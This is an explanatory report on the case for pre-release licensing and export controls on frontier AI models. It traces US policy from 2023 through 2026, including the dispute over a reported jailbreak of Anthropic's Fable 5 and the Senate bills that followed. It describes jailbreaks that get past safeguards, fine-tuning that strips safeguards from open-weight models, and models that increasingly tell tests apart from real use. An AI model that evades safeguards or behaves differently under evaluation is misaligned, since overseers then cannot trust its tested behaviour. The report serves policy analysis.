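# Catastrophic-risk arguments for pre-release licensing and export controls on frontier AI models

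## What licensing and export control mean for an AI model, and the argument from catastrophe

Governments can use pre-release licensing and export control to restrict the most capable AI models. Pre-release licensing forbids a developer to release a model until a public authority has approved it, and export control forbids a developer to send a model to certain foreign destinations or persons without a government licence. People who favour either one usually cite catastrophic risk, the possibility that a model might help someone carry out a biological, nuclear or cyber attack that kills many people or does enormous damage.

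Early proposals to license AI models date from 2023. In testimony to the US Senate, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, both backed licensing, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in a proposed framework for an AI law. *Certified Safe* (2024) collects these proposals. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a control on certain model weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). That September, California enacted SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access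 to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme of government review before release. Ten days later the administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models; the controls lasted 18 days. In July members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers.

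### How a model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early argument for regulation, instead defines it as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a new model can do.

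Legislators have wanted something easier to measure and have mostly settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (full text: AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that figure might exceed the computation used to train any model up to then.

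Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs vastly less, so, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, far more people could afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one.

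Developers share their models to different degrees. A company may keep a model to itself, offer it through an app, or let other firms' software send it requests through a programming interface. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model. In all these cases, the weights stay on machines the company controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them at home or on a rented server, even if the developer does not publish the training data or code.

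This difference matters more to a regulator than almost anything else about a model. A company that hosts its model can watch how people use it, close an account, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the whole model off. Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers when the export controls of June 2026 arrived. Hosting also gives a developer's safeguards a chance to work. These are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Users constantly look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these safeguards, but the host can at least spot a jailbreak and respond to it.

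None of this applies to published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, and that no one can recall the copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that someone else has stored. Even weights released to a limited group can become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

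Theft can put closed weights into the same position, even before the model is released. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of closed weights, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Licensing, review and export control

Pre-release licensing lets an authority refuse a model before its release, the only point at which refusal can prevent everything that would follow. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and for keeping those that fail off the market, much as the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. The authority could also approve a model on conditions, for instance that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get it first.

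Such an authority can correct a wrongful refusal more easily than a wrongful approval. If it wrongly refuses a model, it can reverse the decision a month later, having only delayed the release. If it wrongly approves a hosted model, it can order the company to withdraw it, but that doesn't undo any harm done in the meantime. Sexton wants decisions to be reversible "to whatever extent possible", but approval to publish weights is almost impossible to reverse once people have downloaded them. The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, a distinction people tend to miss when they discuss licensing "AI models" in general.

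Requiring a licence for release also leaves gaps, and its reach depends largely on how the law defines release. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A licensing rule with the same definition would not cover a developer's internal use of a model or prevent theft. SB 53 addresses internal use separately by requiring large developers to report their assessments of its risks to a state office. Anderljung and colleagues recognised the problem early and raised the possibility of licensing development as well as deployment, which would be a much heavier intervention. National licences also do not bind foreign developers who publish weights from abroad.

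Pre-release review is weaker by design. Government experts test the model but have no legal power to block its release. The current US example is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order covers models that pass a threshold of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency applies using classified tests. Biological and nuclear capabilities are not considered. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Developers can also submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Such reviews can warn officials early and give defenders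 time to patch their systems, but they cannot stop a developer who decides to go ahead despite a warning or who never takes part.

Export controls instead govern who receives an item and where. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country in any manner. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An American laboratory that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own offices has legally exported it to that engineer's country of nationality. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that permanent residents and people with protected status do not count as foreign for this purpose. BIS can impose such requirements through a general rule or through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that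 it now needs a licence.

A short-lived US rule of January 2025 applied export control to model weights. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, such as when a developer moved closed weights to an overseas data centre. Officials would normally approve applications for a favoured group of countries and refuse the rest. The rule did not cover the weights of published open-weight models, because US export rules do not apply to "published" software and technology. Export control can keep secret weights out of foreign hands, but it does little about open release, which cannot be reversed, and nothing about an attacker who is a US citizen at home.

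Hosted models also fit the scheme awkwardly. A person abroad who types a question into one receives text and never touches the weights, so it is not obvious that the company has exported anything. The June 2026 directive avoided this problem by barring foreign nationals from access to the models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to comply, which shows that an export control can have the effect of a ban.

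### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk generally means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from a single event. California's SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures. These figures are a political choice rather than a finding. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version of the definition set the threshold at 100 people.

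The damage counts only if the model also played one of three parts. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A criminal who directs a model step by step in writing destructive malware has not caused a "catastrophic risk" under California law, because a human supervised the work and malware is not on the list of weapons. Many people would expect the law to cover this case, and the sponsors of the federal bill closed the gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

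Both texts exclude harm from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion puts a contested idea, marginal risk, into law. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what existing tools and information already make possible. If a model only repeats a textbook, its marginal risk is near zero, however alarming the answer looks. Researchers use a related term, uplift, for how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than without it. Bengio and colleagues caution against measuring each release only against the last, because a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

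### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom set out the whole argument in steps, but most versions of it rest on five claims.

1. Frontier models give, or soon will give, real help towards biological, nuclear or cyber attacks.
2. The harm from such an attack would be very large and hard to reverse.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost of that harm.
4. Tests before release can find the danger.
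5. The state can hold back dangerous models at an acceptable cost.

If all five claims are true, it is hard to see why the developer alone should decide whether to release a model. But some of the claims are much better supported than others.

"Real help" means different things for different weapons, because attackers lack different things. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon mostly lacks skill. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, acknowledges that building an engineered virus from an AI design is not trivial, but notes that the technical barriers keep falling. A state or terrorist group that wants a nuclear weapon mostly lacks enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice cannot supply. Both are hard to get, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Cyber attackers mostly lack time and labour. A model can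 do some of their work itself, and its output can cause damage without a laboratory or reactor. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that, as of February 2026, AI had contributed most by scaling up the preparatory stages of attacks. Evidence of uplift in one field is therefore a poor guide to uplift in the others. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, likewise expect AI to affect nuclear and biological threats in different ways.

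Advocates want approval before release, rather than only penalties afterwards, because the potential harm is so large. A court can fine a company after an epidemic, but the fine cannot undo the deaths, and the damage may exceed what any company could pay.

The claim about cost to developers is ordinary economics. A company has less reason than society to prevent harm that falls on third parties, even if no one at the company is reckless. Competition makes this worse because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic, which had just lost two products to a government order, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a transparent statutory process.

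The testing premise causes the most trouble within the argument. Anderljung and colleagues began their case for regulation by observing that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, sometimes until well after release. Bengio and colleagues report that test results do not reliably predict behaviour in the world, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If so, a company's own assurances are less reliable, which strengthens the case for outside control, but the licensing authority has to rely on much the same tests. An advocate can answer that the burden of proof under uncertainty should fall on the developer, so that a doubtful model stays unreleased. This answer is coherent, but it makes the argument depend more on the last premise, because an authority that refuses whenever it is unsure will refuse many harmless models.

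Those refusals also hinder legitimate work, because abilities that help an attacker usually help a vaccine researcher or a network defender too. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every measure against bad uses hinders good ones. Sexton favours mandatory vetting but warns that agencies can take years to decide while developers release models every few months, and that a future White House could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

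The case for licensing depends on all five claims. It depends most on the claim about testing, because the authority has to judge each model separately, before the public has used it. The case for voluntary review also requires tests that work, but it requires only a weaker version of the claim about incentives, because it assumes that developers will act on bad results.

Export control largely doesn't need the testing premise. Officials can restrict a whole class of closed weights by compute threshold and destination, as BIS did in January 2025, without establishing what any particular model can do. Export control needs the first two premises as much as licensing does, and its version of the third is that the developer's interest in foreign sales diverges from the country's security. Unlike licensing, it also assumes that the people to worry about are foreign. Its version of the last premise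 requires both that the state keep the weights from leaving and that the foreign recipient have no good substitute, whether home-built, stolen or freely downloaded.

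## How the United States came to review and restrict models in 2026

For its first fifteen months, the second Trump administration wanted as little control over AI models as possible. Three days after taking office, Donald Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, mainly against China, and officials thought a hands-off policy would help the United States win it. That policy changed over about two months in the spring of 2026, largely because of one model.

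### From Mythos Preview to a cancelled signing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair software flaws. When Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, the White House objected, weeks before it had any scheme for reviewing models. Officials cited national security and questioned whether the company had enough computing power to serve both the new users and the government.

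Anthropic and the government already had a poor relationship. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By early May, however, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that label and use Anthropic's newer models, according to *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by then, so the problem officials faced was no longer limited to one company's product.

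On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under new agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for making the tests public.

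An executive order was supposed to follow within weeks. Under a draft, the government would ask developers for 90 days' access to a model before its release. Companies complained of overregulation, and Trump called off the signing on 21 May. The version he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, the chief White House adviser on AI, had made sure the order was voluntary and avoided licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June. Sacks worried about "regulatory capture", in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

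### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order concerns defending computer networks. In section 2, Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the security of government systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 deals with access to models. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete its two tasks.

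One task was to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in this part of the order. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may train a model without knowing what score would bring the model under review.

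The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might need such tools.

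The White House text places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks earlier than the public launch, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The 30 days are a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could take part while giving government testers only a few days.

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with pathogens or nuclear weapons. Many arguments for licensing begin with biological weapons, but the main federal scheme for reviewing models left them out. CAISI could still examine such risks under its own agreements. In June, however, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*,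 which cited the Wall Street Journal.

Section 3 ends by disclaiming mandatory licensing, but this only stops officials from basing a licensing requirement on section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the administration had moved to create exactly the licensing regime that the order disclaimed. The Commerce Department's action is compatible with the order's wording, but a company that read the order on 2 June could reasonably have expected the government not to force anything on it.

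The Congressional Research Service identified other weaknesses in the scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. If the scheme worked as intended, federal systems would hold sensitive details of several companies' models, which would make those systems an attractive target.

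### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

That Friday Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, PBS reported. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on both models everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios. Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer the models, and would face penalties for not complying.

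Anthropic said the directive barred "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. The difference in wording between the two accounts could matter to many people, because permanent residents are foreign nationals in ordinary English but not foreign persons under export rules.

The directive applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the directive did not bar. Anthropic explained this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

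An administration official told Axios that the government was alarmed by another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos, asked Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls when Anthropic did not. Bove, citing Politico, likewise reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems.

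The official's two reasons would justify different controls. If the jailbreak was the problem, Anthropic could remove the need for controls by fixing its safeguards. But if the government needed time to protect its own systems, it had the same reason to control any model with similar abilities, whether or not anyone had jailbroken it. The controls ended on 30 June, two days before the order's first deadlines for federal cyber defence. The timing fits the second reason but may be a coincidence.

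### The dispute over the jailbreak

On the evening of the directive, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same kind of flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would in effect stop all new frontier model releases.

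Government testers had already examined Fable before its launch. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find one eventually. Officials and the company still could not agree on whether the released model was safe enough, even though it had been tested before release with the developer's cooperation.

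Anthropic later gave a more detailed account that went slightly further than its first. It said Amazon researchers had prompted Fable in a way that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation.

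Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while it had two products at stake, but they are specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to repeat. If the comparisons are right, the technique gave users almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and its marginal risk was close to zero.

Officials still had reason to worry. The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a patient attacker might have taken the technique further. Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials saw the safeguards as the only thing keeping those abilities from the public, so any hole was alarming.

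Anthropic's answer to this worry depends on its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may get some of those requests through without unlocking anything seriously harmful. Anthropic said the Amazon finding was of this kind and involved only routine defensive work. The official who spoke to Axios offered no technical evidence to the contrary, so on the public record Anthropic has the stronger case about this jailbreak. The record doesn't show whether officials had other grounds for caution.

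### What ended the controls

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available to users worldwide again the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable passed blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the directive, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

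Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let officials see its threat reports before publication, and join the clearinghouse set up under the June order.
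- It would create teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce ended the licence requirement after Anthropic accepted several security commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. It is unclear how much the government gained, because Anthropic described its commitments as a mix of work already under way and new proposals. The company also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since it had recently filed for a stock market listing and, as Bove points out, investors would dislike the risk of the government switching off its models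 at will.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools (including weaker models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could discover the technique. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. But the companies drafted the scale after the directive, and it didn't bind the government.

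### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available at launch. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, it instead released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

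The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that accuses Trump of abusing power, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic's models had made the review voluntary in name only. It treats OpenAI's limited release as an early effect of those controls, inferring that OpenAI complied with a government request because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI's own statement refers only to its continuing engagement with the government. The request delayed the broad release by about twelve days, without any directive or licence requirement. The think tank wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

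Some investors and executives were more troubled by the unpredictability and told Axios they wanted rules rather than ad hoc decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

In July, attention turned to who could use the models before their general release. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) said that both partner lists now needed government approval, citing a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. The White House said participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC, wrote more cautiously that a government body would gain this authority under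 a new programme called Gold Eagle.

The June order had provided for developers to "collaborate" with officials in selecting partners. If CNBC's anonymous sources are right, within about six weeks developers needed officials' approval to give a model even to the early users they had chosen, which would make the review much closer to licensing. The White House disputed the claim.

### The unpublished framework

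On Monday 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by its deadline, but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies, which agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies that were not invited did not see the framework.

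The June order classifies the method of testing models but not the framework itself, which observers had expected to read. But the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The public therefore did not know which models the framework covered, how officials would apply it, or which organisations counted as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

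Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some details on 4 August from sources who had heard about the meetings. They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, which exempts open models. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second phrase could extend the review beyond the cyber threats named in the order, or it could be a loose description of them.

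The sources also said that during the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing that late lets the government examine something close to what the public will get, but it leaves the company little time to fix a serious problem before release.

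By early September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview. On 10 September the White House had still not released the framework, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

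### The autumn accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a further voluntary agreement. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor for those controls, and a committee of each company's board to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. The accord relied on auditors and company boards for oversight, whereas the June order relied on government testers.

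On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

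The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. That week its leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among them, was to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a White House account that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. They did decide to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI, including biosecurity, which the benchmark in the June order leaves out.

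## The case for government approval before release

Under the voluntary scheme of 2026, a developer still decided whether to release its own model, unless the Commerce Department used export law to intervene. Supporters of pre-release licensing want Congress to give a public authority the final say. They were making this case three years before Mythos, and the first detailed version included more conditions than the bills that followed.

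### Three problems and a licence

Anderljung and colleagues based their 2023 case on three problems. The first, which they call the unexpected capabilities problem, is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, had appeared suddenly in several models. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. A model can also become more capable after release. For example, users found that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, with no change to its weights.

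The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users can jailbreak the model, and whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the developer can't see. The problem is worse when a model has abilities its developer doesn't know about, because the developer won't think to guard against them.

The proliferation problem is that AI abilities spread from one developer to others. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed a better language model, Gopher. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had an open-source equivalent after two years. Within that time, a dangerous ability may have reached criminals or hostile governments, whom no regulator can supervise.

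If these arguments are right, penalties imposed after harm occurs would come too late, and rules for particular industries would not cover the people most likely to cause it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed a licence for wide deployment, which a developer would get and keep by showing that it met safety standards. These would include risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts and continued monitoring after release. The licence would depend on the developer's conduct as well as the model's capabilities.

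The unexpected capabilities problem also counts against prior approval. The paper quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that you have to deploy a model "to a million people" before you discover some of what it can do. An authority that tests a model for a month will miss some of those capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues propose regulating a model throughout its life and repeating the risk assessment when new information arrives. That is sensible, but it supports gradual release under supervision at least as much as a single decision before release.

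They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023, they thought, might be too burdensome. Before any strict regime, they wanted investment in standards and tests, regulators with enough expertise, and care not to burden smaller firms. For dangerous models, though, they thought a development licence might be needed as well, which could require good security and a risk assessment before training began.

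Politicians took up the idea before anyone had met these conditions. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license models above a certain capability level and revoke the licences of developers who broke the rules. Jason Matheny's proposal, which Anderljung and colleagues quote, combined licensing with export control. He wanted guarantees of security before deployment and wanted to stop the most capable tools from being "freely shared around the world, including to our competitors".

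In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Its scope therefore extended well beyond catastrophic risk. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a narrower framework focused on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. That December it became a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

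Romney's bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the body responsible for nuclear weapons, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber. It also covered data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full capacity would reach the model threshold in about twelve days. The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

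### How the 2025 Senate bill would work

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal followed up with U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which sets out most of the mechanisms that an approval regime would need.

The bill covers any developer that takes steps to start training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the energy secretary may propose a better definition, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution. Covered developers must take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and must give officials the model's code, training data and weights on request.

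Officials would test the model in secret to estimate how likely it is to cause an "adverse AI incident". They would use jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect from attackers and testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. The definition of an incident includes a model escaping human control, a foreign adversary or terrorist group turning it into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory protocol, but they probably could not test how it will affect wages.

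The developer receives a formal report on the risks. Nobody may deploy a covered model or publish its weights without first taking part and handing over the required materials. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no stated maximum. A year's violation would cost at least $365 million, about as much as developing some leading models from scratch. A developer that refuses to take part faces the fine even if it never releases its model, so the bill also covers internal use.

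Under the bill, however, a developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release a model that had failed every test. S. 2938 is therefore a compulsory review rather than a licensing law, although people often describe it as a step towards licensing and its sponsors clearly intended it as one. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a similar sequence, with testing first and a decision about licensing afterwards.

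Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation, and points out that it provides no new money. The bill doesn't say when a developer has finished "participating", and it sets no deadline for the tests. Depending on how suspicious it was, the department could let a release go ahead the next day or hold it up for months by asking for more material. To turn the bill into a true approval regime, Congress would have to add a standard that models must meet, a deadline for the decision, and probably a right of appeal.

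The design has had some influence. One title of a bill from Senator Blackburn's office covers AI risk, and its section headings include the same obligation to participate and the same evaluation programme.

### Proposals after the June order

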